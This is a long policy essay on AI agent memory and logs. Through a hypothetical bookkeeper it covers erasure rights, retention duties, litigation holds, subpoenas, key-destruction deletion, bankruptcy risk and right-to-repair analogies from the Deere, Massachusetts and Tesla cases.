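Suppose Mr Harlow emails the bookkeeper on 4 December 2026 to say that he is moving to another bookkeeper and wants her agent to forget him. He is a sole trader, so information about his business is also personal data about him. She has until 4 January 2027 to respond.

Her agent reads the email before she does, and the harness sends it to the developer's servers along with the memory file. His request to be forgotten therefore creates another copy of his details. The dates below assume that she sends the developer nothing more about him, that her mail provider erases deleted mail after 30 days, and that she keeps each weekly laptop backup for 90 days.

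| Copy | Who has to act | What they do | Gone by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in the memory file | Bookkeeper | Deletes them | 4 December 2026 |
| Summaries and search index made from the notes | Bookkeeper | Rebuilds them without his details | 4 December 2026 |
| Session transcripts on her laptop | Bookkeeper, or the harness automatically | Deletes them now, or after 30 days | 3 January 2027 |
| Emails she has no duty to keep | Bookkeeper, then her mail provider | Deletes them; the provider empties its bin | 3 January 2027 |
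| Developer's copy of the prompts | Developer | Deletes it after 30 days | 3 January 2027 |
| Backups of her laptop, the last from 29 November | Bookkeeper | Lets them expire | 27 February 2027 |
| Any session that the developer flagged | Developer | May keep it for up to two years | 4 December 2028 |
| Payment entries in the action log, with invoices | Bookkeeper | Keeps them for five years, then deletes them | 4 December 2031 |
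| Records at the bank and suppliers | Each of them | Follow their own legal duties | Varies |

The developer's ordinary copy expires one day before the bookkeeper's deadline, a margin she could easily lose. If a supplier emailed her about Mr Harlow on 15 December and the agent read the email, the developer would have his name until 14 January. Before she starts deleting, she should therefore stop the agent from reading anything about him.

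Restoring a backup can bring back deleted records. If her laptop failed in January and she restored the backup from 29 November, the agent would have the note about his cash flow again. She needs a short list of deletions to repeat after any restoration, and the list has to identify him somehow. The ICO accepts that data may remain in a backup until the organisation overwrites it, as long as nobody uses it in the meantime and the person knows what will happen.

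The bookkeeper can do little about copies that have already reached other people. In the Grok Bot case, the agent posted chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack. Deleting the agent's memory would not have removed the post. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask whether users can trust a promise that deletion reaches every backup and training set. A subscriber who had allowed training would have more reason to doubt such a promise than the bookkeeper would.

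Mr Harlow at least knows whom to ask. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse may hold information about people who have never used it, and that they cannot opt out.

### Keeping information out of memory

Information the agent never stores doesn't need to be deleted. For *What should AI forget?*, published in October 2026, researchers asked 146 people about times when they had told an AI system something and later wanted it forgotten. They derived 15 categories from 179 such incidents. Some, such as health and finances, are familiar from privacy law, but others, such as negative self-image and conflicts with colleagues or friends, are not. Preferences could also differ within a single subject. For example, a user might not mind an assistant remembering that they work in technology but not want it to remember that they are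 looking for another job.

Several participants had tried to delete the information but still doubted whether it was "truly gone". Existing controls also tend to come at the wrong time. A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of memory, but the user has to choose it before saying anything, and some participants had said more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk.

The researchers built a system called FENCE, in which the user chooses categories in advance and a small model on the local machine checks each message against them. If a message matches, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and, by default, deletes it from its own database after 24 hours. In hour-long sessions, 15 people rated FENCE as more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories by hand. These ratings are encouraging, but they measure the participants' confidence, not how much information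 the system kept out.

FENCE also shows how a deletion can be incomplete. It gets its replies from Google's Gemini through an API, so deleting a "vanishing" conversation from FENCE's database doesn't delete Google's copy. FENCE's categories would also suit the bookkeeper poorly, because it protects all 15 by default, including financial information, and an agent that remembered nothing about anyone's finances would be of little use to her. She needs a narrower rule that lets the agent remember payment instructions but not speculation about why a client pays late.

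### Duties to keep records

Deletion has drawbacks too. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an agent to forget his peanut allergy for privacy reasons and months later asks it to order lunch. Another drawback, which the law recognises, is that other people may need the records.

UK anti-money-laundering rules require bookkeepers to keep records of identity checks on clients, and enough documents to reconstruct the transactions, for five years after the business relationship ends. They must then delete the personal data unless they have another legal reason to keep it. The December 2031 date in the table comes from these rules.

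Tax law separately requires Mr Harlow, as a sole trader, to keep business records for at least five years after the 31 January deadline for the tax return, so he will need the records for the year to April 2027 until at least January 2033. If the bookkeeper's agent has the only copy of an invoice, the bookkeeper should give it to him before she deletes anything. Otherwise, he could exercise his right to erasure and then be unable to answer a tax inspector.

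Other sectors have their own retention periods. US stockbrokers must keep their business communications for at least three years, including any that an agent writes to their clients. Federal law requires online providers that report apparent child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house to preserve the contents of the report for a year. The EU's AI Act will require the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

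A litigation hold is less predictable. When somebody is suing or is likely to sue, the parties have to stop deleting relevant evidence, including anything that would normally expire automatically. Suppose Mr Harlow also asks in his email for the return of the £618.40 he lost in the payment to Calder Fixings. The bookkeeper should then keep the log entries, her instructions to the agent and any notes about Calder, even though he has asked her to delete everything. If she deleted it all, a court might think she had destroyed evidence against herself. In England he generally has six years to bring a claim for breach of contract, so he could sue as late as November 2032.

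She would also have to act quickly. The developer's copy could show what the model received when it made the payment, but the developer deletes it after 30 days unless somebody asks for it to be kept. Developers make exceptions for flagged sessions because safety investigations have the same difficulty.

Very few of these duties apply to agent memory itself. Tax and money-laundering rules cover transactions, which are recorded in the action log and the invoices. An owner doesn't have to keep a note about Mr Harlow's temperament unless it becomes relevant to a dispute. If she stores memory separately from transaction records, she can delete the note without touching those records. If the harness mixes them in a single transcript, she has to edit it line by line or keep more than she needs to.

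### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In 2025 a litigation hold preserved ChatGPT conversations that a very large number of people, uninvolved in the lawsuit, had chosen to delete. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. They also suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall would be especially likely to delete the conversation afterwards.

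On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June over OpenAI's objection. Judge Wang denied requests by ChatGPT users to intervene.

Who was exempt depended on the product and the contract:

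| Covered by the order | Not covered |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| API customers on ordinary terms | API customers using zero data retention |

If the bookkeeper's agent had called an OpenAI model on ordinary business terms, the court order would have required OpenAI to keep her clients' emails beyond the usual 30 days. Mr Harlow would have had no notice of this and no practical way to object. A bank with zero data retention would have been unaffected, because under its contract there were no stored logs to preserve. A developer can restrict its own staff but can't refuse a court order, so the risk of such an order is a stronger argument for zero retention than the risk of a curious employee.

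The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang formally lifted the order on 9 October. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days. It still had to keep the data from April to September 2025 that it had already set aside, and to continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025 might therefore still have existed in October.

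The publishers then asked OpenAI for a random sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. They had originally wanted 120 million. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. In December she refused to reconsider, and Judge Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. The judges found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access to the logs were sufficient protection. They also held that conversations that didn't reproduce any articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

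OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would mean fewer than 2,000 were relevant. Removing names and addresses also protects privacy less in a conversation than in a spreadsheet, because someone describing a divorce or a failing business may be recognisable from the story alone.

The sample consisted of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Most of the people in it had probably never tried to delete anything. The preservation order attracted more attention, but the later order was more serious for users because it gave their conversations to the other side's lawyers and experts, rather than just extending storage.

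The orders are also hard to reconcile with Article 17. Its exception for legal obligations covers duties under EU or member state law, or under domestic law in the British version, so an American court order doesn't qualify by itself. A company might rely on the exception for legal claims instead, but it would have to explain why it needed a particular European user's chat to defend itself in a lawsuit brought by a New York newspaper.

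### Who receives the subpoena

A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence. Frazier and Joseph list subpoenas, along with misuse and breaches, among the risks that grow the longer a memory exists. A subpoena usually goes to whoever has the records, so custody affects who can contest it. If the bookkeeper has the only copy, an opponent has to demand it from her, and she can argue that the demand is too broad and point out which parts are confidential. If the developer also has a copy, the demand may go to the developer instead, and she may not learn of it, because some orders forbid the developer to tell her. The developer also has less reason than she does to spend money on defending Mr Harlow's privacy.

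Moving the records to somebody else doesn't free the user from disclosing them. Under the rules of the English civil courts, a party "controls" a document if she possesses it, has a right to possess it, or has a right to inspect it or take copies. A user who can copy a record out of a developer's service therefore has a duty to produce it, and an opponent can also ask the developer for it.

Having custody of the records doesn't make them secret either. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a financial executive facing fraud charges had used the consumer version of Claude to write about his possible defences and later sent the results to his lawyers. Federal agents found about thirty of these documents when they searched his home, so the government never needed to ask Anthropic for them. In February, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the documents.

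Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff held that Claude isn't a lawyer, and that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to the authorities. He also held that sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. Rakoff rejected the separate protection for "work product", or material prepared for litigation, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. He suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

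In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached a more protective result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff in an employment case was representing herself with help from ChatGPT, and the defendant wanted to see what she had typed. The judge held that this was her work product and that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one didn't amount to showing her notes to an opponent. The facts help reconcile the two rulings, since Warner had no lawyer and was preparing her own case, whereas Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked for the documents.

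Running an open-weight model on the owner's computer would weaken only one of Rakoff's reasons, that the company's privacy policy allowed disclosure. The software still wouldn't be a lawyer, and investigators with a warrant could still take the computer. Both decisions come from American trial courts and don't bind judges elsewhere, including in Britain, where the bookkeeper works. If she asks her agent whether she is liable for the Calder payment, she would be unwise to assume that nobody else will ever read the answer.

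### Destroying the key instead of the entry

A tamper-evident log makes deletion harder, because removing one entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. One solution is to encrypt each entry under its own key before adding it to the log, and calculate the fingerprints from the encrypted text. The owner can then "delete" an entry by destroying its key. The encrypted text stays in the log, so the chain remains intact, but nobody can read the entry.

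A simplified version works with ordinary addition. Take the £412.50 payment to Northgate Timber, write it as 41250, add a random five-digit key and keep the last five digits:

```
41250 + 73904 = 115154   →  log stores 15154
```

Anyone with the key can subtract it and recover the amount. Once the key is gone, 15154 could stand for any payment below £1,000. The key 73904 gives £412.50, but 53314 would give £618.40, and nothing in the log shows which key was the real one. Practical systems encrypt the whole entry using a standard cipher with a much longer key, which makes trying every possible key infeasible.

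The keys take up far less space than the text, about 320 kilobytes for 10,000 entries at 32 bytes each, so the bookkeeper could store them in a file that her ordinary backups leave out. She could also destroy them on a schedule, so that the entries about Mr Harlow would stay readable only until December 2031. If he sued before then, she would keep the keys for longer.

This method does not erase the copy in the developer's traffic, the bank's records, or a memory that the agent formed after reading the entry. If a copy of the key survives, the entry can still be read. The US standards agency NIST accepts destroying keys for wiping storage devices, but warns against relying on it if the device ever held the data unencrypted or if somebody may have backed up the key. The log may also still show that something happened at 09:14 on 12 November and roughly how long the entry was. The client's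 name remains too if it was left unencrypted so that the bookkeeper could find the client's entries.

Many entries also concern two people. The entry for the Northgate payment describes both Mr Harlow and his supplier but has only one key, so destroying that key to delete one person's record deletes the other's too. The owner could encrypt each person's details separately, but this would make the log more complicated.

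An owner could also abuse the method. If the bookkeeper destroyed the key to the Calder entry the day after the payment, every fingerprint would still match, and an auditor couldn't distinguish a lawful erasure from a cover-up. The log should therefore record the date and reason for each destruction in a new entry. For entries that the law requires her to keep, a second person could hold a spare key until the retention period ended, without needing a copy of the log.

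It isn't settled whether a regulator would always treat encrypted text that can no longer be read as erased. The argument that it should count as erased is good if nobody can recover the key, since the text then reveals almost nothing about anyone. The argument is weaker if the entry has to stay secret for decades, because someone may eventually break the cipher.

### When the holder is sold or goes bankrupt

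An owner may trust the company that holds her agent's memory, but that company can be sold. Customers of 23andMe faced this risk when the company, which had sold genetic tests to about 15 million people, filed for bankruptcy in the United States in March 2025. Their genetic data was among its most valuable assets, and its privacy policy had allowed it to transfer the data in a sale or bankruptcy.

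California's attorney general urged 23andMe's customers to delete their data, and by June about 1.9 million had asked the company to do so. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of $256 million. More than two dozen states then sued, arguing that 23andMe couldn't sell such data without each customer's consent. A non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder, eventually outbid Regeneron with $305 million, and the court approved the sale on 27 June. The buyer promised to keep to the existing privacy policy and honour deletion requests.

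The outcome was milder than many customers had feared, but it depended on who made the highest bid. Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data generally can't sell that data without a review by a privacy ombudsman and the court's approval. This protection depends on the policy, and a company can write one that allows sales.

Even the 23andMe customers who asked for deletion didn't get everything deleted. The company's policy said that it and its laboratories would retain genetic information, date of birth and sex where laboratory laws required it, and the company couldn't withdraw data from completed research. A developer in the same position would also keep things such as flagged sessions, records under a litigation hold and models it had trained on consumers' chats.

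A company that keeps an agent's memory would have a similar asset to sell, and its subscribers would be in much the same position as 23andMe's customers. The memory might describe a subscriber's health and finances, and a buyer could want it for advertising, insurance or training models. The bookkeeper's business contract is somewhat safer, because a processor holds her clients' data to carry out her instructions and has no right to sell it for a buyer's own purposes. But a bankrupt company may also switch off its servers. If it had her only copy of the payment log, she would lose records the law requires her to keep.

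Keeping the records herself protects her against both dangers. If they are on her own disk and the developer deletes its copy after 30 days, a buyer gets at most a month of her traffic and any flagged sessions. If the developer suddenly closes, she loses only the model. If another company has to store the records, she can encrypt them with keys that only she holds. A buyer then couldn't read them but could delete them, so she would still need a second copy.

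Mr Harlow faces the same risk indirectly. If the bookkeeper retires and sells her practice, the purchaser may expect to receive the agent's memory along with the client list. The purchaser needs the invoices and payment instructions of the clients who stay, but has no obvious need for a note about the cash flow of a former client like Mr Harlow. The simplest way to keep that note from the purchaser is for the bookkeeper to have deleted it, including from backups, when Mr Harlow asked.

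## What the right to repair tractors and cars shows

Owners of tractors and cars have argued with manufacturers for more than a decade about who may read a machine's records and change its software. The owners want a right to repair, which would give them access to the data, tools and parts needed to diagnose and fix a product they own. For an agent's records, such a right may be more useful than ownership, because it depends on what the owner needs to do and doesn't require settling whose property the data is.

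### Repairing a machine that runs on software

Small computers called electronic control units run much of a modern tractor, and a replacement unit may not work until somebody installs the right software. Repairing a tractor now involves at least four jobs, each with a rough equivalent for the bookkeeper's agent.

| Job | On a tractor | On the bookkeeper's agent | What may stop her |
|---|---|---|---|
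| Diagnosing a fault | Reading fault codes and stored sensor readings | Reading the action log | The model's reasoning is encrypted |
| Fixing it | Clearing the fault or reinstalling software | Correcting a false note in memory | Summaries she can't open may repeat the error |
| Changing settings | Recalibrating the machine | Editing the agent's instructions | The model may not follow them reliably |
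| Replacing a part | Fitting a new control unit and pairing it with the machine | Swapping the model | The new model can't use the old one's encrypted records |

It is harder to know when an agent is fixed. A tractor has factory specifications to meet, but nobody has written a specification for how often a model should obey a spending limit. Suppose the agent ignores the £500 limit on one large invoice in 50. The bookkeeper rewrites the instruction and tries it on 50 old invoices, all over the limit. Even if the new wording makes no difference, she has a good chance of seeing no mistakes:

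```
(49/50)^50 = 0.36
```

She would need 149 clean tests to bring that chance below 5%. Putting the limit in the harness's code is a better fix, because the harness can then block the payment whatever the model outputs.

### John Deere's diagnostic software

Deere's dealers diagnose and reprogram its machines with a software tool called Service ADVISOR. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and five states sued Deere in 2025. According to the FTC, only Deere makes tools that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment, and it gave the full versions only to dealers. Farmers therefore had to pay a dealer for many repairs and wait their turn, which is costly at harvest. The FTC and the states sought access to the full tool for owners and independent repair shops, Equipment World reported.

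Deere called the suit baseless. It argued that it couldn't monopolise repair services because it doesn't provide them directly (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). In 2015 it had already asked the US Copyright Office not to let owners bypass the locks on vehicle software, warning of risks to safety and emissions controls and of competitors copying its code. It also said that a buyer gets only an implied licence to use the tractor's software.

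The parties settled on 8 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer owners and independent shops repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. The tools must let them read and clear fault codes, view live and stored readings, reprogram control units, and reset electronic locks that prevent a repair. Deere can charge for them on "fair and reasonable terms", which depend partly on what dealers pay and what owners can afford. Deere keeps its intellectual property and can require a repair shop to have the owner's consent before working on a machine. Farmers can therefore use the software without getting the code, which answers much of the argument about secrets.

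Owners' rights under the order depend on what dealers have. Deere has to offer owners a new tool only once more than half of its US dealer locations can use it, and the definition of a repair tool excludes information that Deere doesn't distribute outside the company. Anthropic once told customers who needed a model's full reasoning to contact its sales team. Under a rule like Deere's, the bookkeeper could buy the same access if Anthropic gave the reasoning to some large customers, but she would have no claim to it if Anthropic gave it to nobody.

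Farmers had also sued Deere, which agreed in April to settle for $99 million. The court gave preliminary approval in May, according to Paul, Weiss. Willie Cade, a longtime repair advocate, calculated for 404 Media that each farmer would get about $395 after legal fees. He also objected that the claims process relies on records of labour hours that only Deere holds. A farmer who thinks Deere overcharged him would have to rely on Deere's data to prove it.

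The FTC order becomes legally binding only when Judge Iain Johnston signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. It has until 31 December 2026 to deliver several functions, including reprogramming without an internet connection. Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports that advocates welcomed the deal but that it raised questions about why the government hadn't gone to trial. A trial might have produced a ruling on whether withholding repair software is illegal. The settlement binds only Deere, which admitted nothing, and lasts ten years.

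### Massachusetts and the danger of remote access

Many cars use a technology called telematics to send data wirelessly to their manufacturer, and a local garage may never see that data. In November 2020, about three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved the Data Access Law to change this. From model year 2022, cars that use telematics must have "an inter-operable, standardized and open access platform", according to Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025). Owners can see the car's "mechanical data" in a mobile app and authorise an independent shop to see it too. The law also covers commands a shop needs to send the car during a repair.

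The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, sued before the law took effect, arguing that federal safety law overrides the state law and that an open platform would expose cars to hackers. Subaru and Kia disabled telematics in their newer cars. The Massachusetts *Attorney General's Supplemental Brief on Post-Trial Evidence* (2022) argued that this proved the two companies could comply immediately. They could, but disabling telematics did little for owners who wanted the data. A developer could respond to an access law for agents in the same way, by not offering memory where the law applies.

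In June 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, told carmakers not to comply. It warned that an attacker with open remote access could interfere with steering, acceleration or braking, possibly in many cars at once. That August it accepted a compromise that let carmakers provide access over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, so anyone using it would have to be near the car.

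NHTSA was mainly worried about remote commands, which are a much better reason to stop outsiders from changing a machine than to stop its owner from reading the records. The same distinction is useful for agents. A repairer who can write to an agent's memory over the internet could plant false entries in it, and if thousands of owners used the same repair service, anyone who broke into that service could reach all their agents. The equivalent of Bluetooth would be for the repairer to work on the bookkeeper's own machine, with permission that ends when the visit does.

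The association lost in February 2025. The judge held that it lacked standing to sue and hadn't shown that the law obstructed federal policy (MLex, *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked*, 2025). The association told WBUR (2025) that the decision would create "potential security risks" and later appealed. At the appeal hearing in February 2026, one judge said she was "troubled" by parts of the law (Bigelow, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*, 2026). The judges urged the two sides to find a technical solution through mediation, but the attorney general refused, partly because she had no power to amend the law.

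*Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) reports that the appeal court still hadn't ruled by 24 August. Maine has a similar law, but carmakers have until September 2027 to provide the platform, and the association is challenging that law too. In Congress, a House committee advanced a national repair bill in May only after removing its provisions on telematics. Legislators seem much more willing to require access to the information that dealers already get than to data sent straight from the product to its maker. That is discouraging for users who want control of an agent's memory and logs, since most of the data in dispute is sent straight to the maker.

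### The Tesla crash data that was in two places

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla and wanted the "collision snapshot", a package of data that could show what the car's cameras had detected.

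The car sent the snapshot to Tesla right after the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. When the plaintiffs asked for crash data in 2023, Tesla searched its indexes, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one.

In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs searched a copy of the data and, within minutes, found the snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it. The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact if the speed stayed at 62 mph. Tesla argued this showed that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching,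 while the plaintiffs argued it showed that the car had failed to warn him.

Tesla opposed sanctions by arguing that it had failed to find the data, not that it had a right to withhold it. A Tesla engineer's testimony suggested that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. The order held that Tesla had been negligent and required it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of getting and testing the data.

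A jury awarded $243 million against Tesla in August 2025 and held it 33% responsible for the crash. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting the company, listed the appeal as pending in August. The appeal concerns liability and damages, so it probably won't settle who should hold crash data.

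If Tesla had held the only copy, the plaintiffs would have gone to trial without the snapshot, since Tesla's search had missed it. But leaving the only copy with McGee, the car's owner, would also have been risky, because he bore much of the blame and had reasons to want it gone. Keeping copies in different hands protected the victims better than trusting either the owner or the maker alone. Mr Harlow is in a similar position to the victims over the Calder payment, because he doesn't own the agent, and the bookkeeper and the developer might each prefer to blame the other.

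The case also shows that restarting a system can put evidence at risk. Tesla suggested switching on the car's Autopilot computer to see what was on it, but the plaintiffs' expert warned that this would start automatic processes, such as software updates, that might overwrite the evidence. A harness that automatically deletes old transcripts creates the same danger, so the bookkeeper should copy her log folder before she starts the agent again. She might still be unable to read everything in the copy. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

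### Giving the owner the record, with exceptions

Congress had already dealt with a narrower kind of crash record in the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from the few seconds around a crash. The Act makes this data the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Others may retrieve it only in five situations, most of which have a plausible equivalent for an agent's action log.

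| Who may retrieve a car's data | A possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Someone with authority from a court or similar body | Mr Harlow, if he sues over the Calder payment |
| Anyone the owner or lessee has agreed to, including through a subscription | A repairer, or the developer under its terms of service |
| Federal safety investigators, who must keep identities confidential | A regulator investigating a serious incident |
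| Emergency medical responders | None that is obvious |
| Traffic safety researchers, without identities | Researchers studying how often agents break their limits |

This kind of ownership is more useful than an unconditional claim because the Act specifies in advance who can override the owner. The Act makes no exception for the carmaker, which needs the owner's consent but can get it through a subscription agreement that few buyers read closely. Separate federal rules require carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is available to buy; without such a rule, owners could be unable to read their own data.

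But the Act would have done little for the victims in Key Largo. It covers data that the recorder retains, and the federal definition of a recorder's data excludes audio and video. Tesla's snapshot included camera data, and one copy was on the company's servers. An equivalent law for agents would do little for the bookkeeper if it covered only the log on her disk, which she can already read.

### The EU's rules for connected products

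The EU's Data Act gives people who own, rent or lease a connected product, such as a car, tractor or smart thermostat, a right to the data that their use of it generates, including data held on the maker's servers. The company holding the data must give the user what is readily available to it, free of charge and in the same quality it has itself. If the user asks, it must also pass the data to someone else, such as a repair shop. These rights have applied since 12 September 2025. Products that go on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make this data accessible to the user.

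To protect its trade secrets, the company must identify them and try to agree with the user on safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the data if they can't agree or if the user breaks the agreement. It can refuse access outright only if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the safeguards. Users may not use the data to build a competing product.

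The safety exception is also fairly narrow. The parties can restrict access by contract if access could undermine the product's legal security requirements and, as a result, cause serious harm to people's health, safety or security. A general warning about hackers, like the carmakers' in Massachusetts, would not be enough. A company that refuses on either ground has to notify a public authority, and the user can challenge the decision. This seems better than letting each company weigh its secrets against its customers' needs.

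The Act covers some AI agents, because it applies to "virtual assistants" insofar as they interact with a connected product. Suppose a grower in Ireland has an agent that answers emails and runs the heating in a greenhouse. If the agent killed the tomatoes by lowering the temperature to 12°C at 02:10, the Act would cover the record of that change but not the record of the agent's emails. The Act's recitals also exclude information that a company infers from the data through substantial additional investment, so the grower might get the temperature readings but not the supplier's prediction of when the heater will fail.

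The bookkeeper's agent doesn't control a physical product, and she isn't in the EU, so these rules don't help her. They do show that legislators can create a right of access that includes a procedure for disputed secrets, and that the right can cover data stored on the company's computers.

### Diagnosing faults and proving what happened

The comparison between tractors and agents is strongest when something has gone wrong. A farmer with a stopped tractor and a bookkeeper with a missing £618.40 both need the machine's record to find the cause. They may also need it as evidence against the company that made the machine, so that company should not be the only one to hold it. The bookkeeper should at least be able to read and copy the developer's record of her requests and the model's answers for as long as the developer keeps it.

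Encrypted reasoning is a harder case because the developer wants to protect the data itself. A model's reasoning can help a rival train a model, while a fault code that identifies a failed pressure sensor doesn't help a rival build a tractor. Repair advocates could cite the EU's approach and propose that the developer disclose the reasoning from one disputed session to an identified owner, under a confidentiality agreement. The developer would still need to limit how often each customer could ask, because a rival could otherwise pose as a series of dissatisfied customers.

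### When the records describe other people

The right to repair wasn't designed for records about people. Unlike a tractor's fault codes, the agent's records describe Mr Harlow, his suppliers and sometimes his moods, so a repairer who investigates a payment may end up reading his mail. An owner's consent is enough to let a mechanic examine her engine, but she can't consent on her clients' behalf to a repairer reading records about them.

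Advocates have a partial solution in the Massachusetts law, which limits access to mechanical data. A harness could separate its log in the same way. In this made-up example, a repairer gets only the first entry:

```
mechanical: 14:02:11Z pay_invoice amount=618.40
            limit=500 approval=none result=ok
content:    payee, client, invoice text, related emails
```

A repairer could tell from the mechanical entry alone that the agent never asked for approval and that the harness let the payment through. The repairer could then add a limit in code without learning who Mr Harlow is. But to find out why the model went ahead, the repairer would probably need the content, since the cause may be a sentence in an email. The bookkeeper could read the content herself and show the repairer only the relevant lines.

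Advocates can also say that denying the owner access to the records doesn't protect Mr Harlow if the developer has them too. That is a fair reply to a developer that cites clients' privacy when withholding a log, but it doesn't justify giving more people a copy.

### When the product keeps running on the maker's computers

The bookkeeper can't take apart the model the way a farmer can take apart a tractor, because the model runs on the developer's servers. No repair shop can change it for her without changing it for everyone else. She also pays for a continuing service, so the developer has costs and responsibilities that a manufacturer mostly doesn't have after a sale.

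Repair advocates would answer that a manufacturer shouldn't escape its obligations by moving a function from the machine to a server. The Deere order follows this principle by covering repair functions "whether onboard or remote". If it covered only the tractor, Deere could move its diagnostic software online and withhold it from farmers. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't be able to reduce the owner's power to read and correct an agent's memory by moving that memory from the owner's disk to the developer's servers.

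For the model itself, the useful part of repair law may be the duty to tell owners about defects. The Deere order requires the company to tell owners about recalls and improvement programmes for their machines. If a developer found that its model broke spending limits too often, a similar rule could require it to tell every owner who used the model. The bookkeeper couldn't fix the model, but she could lower the limit, add a check in code or switch to another model before the agent made another mistake.

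Rules on spare parts are harder to apply to AI agents. The EU makes manufacturers of washing machines supply some parts for ten years after the last unit goes on the market, and an owner might similarly want her developer to keep an old model running after its replacement arrives. But keeping a model available for a few customers means reserving expensive computers for it, while storing a pump is cheap. A fixed period of notice, long enough to test the replacement on old invoices, seems a more reasonable demand than ten years.

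### When one owner's logs protect strangers

A farmer who reads his tractor's fault codes takes nothing away from anyone else. An agent's owner who kept all her records to herself could make strangers slightly less safe, because developers need records from many customers to detect stolen keys, slow campaigns of misuse and faults in the model. This is probably the most important difference between an agent and a tractor. Cars are closer to agents in this respect, since manufacturers and NHTSA can use telematics to find defects across a whole fleet.

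The advocates' best reply is that manufacturers could keep their copies of the data. The Deere order gives farmers access to readings but doesn't stop Deere from collecting them, and Massachusetts law gives owners access to a car's data without forbidding the carmaker to receive it. A right to repair therefore supports letting an AI agent's owner read, correct and copy its records and give a repairer access to them, but not letting her exclude the developer or delete its copy. An owner who wants to do either has to argue from privacy or commercial secrecy.

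The safety record doesn't fit this reply as neatly. If a developer showed every customer how its classifiers scored each request, an honest owner could correct mistakes, but a criminal could keep rewording a request until the score fell. The Deere order's treatment of emissions controls suggests a compromise. These controls protect the people who breathe the air around a tractor, and they can force the machine into a very slow "limp mode" when they detect a fault. The order gives owners the means to restart the machine in connection with a repair but doesn't require Deere to help anyone break emissions law. A developer could similarly let the bookkeeper contest a suspension while keeping the live scores private and leaving the classifier on.
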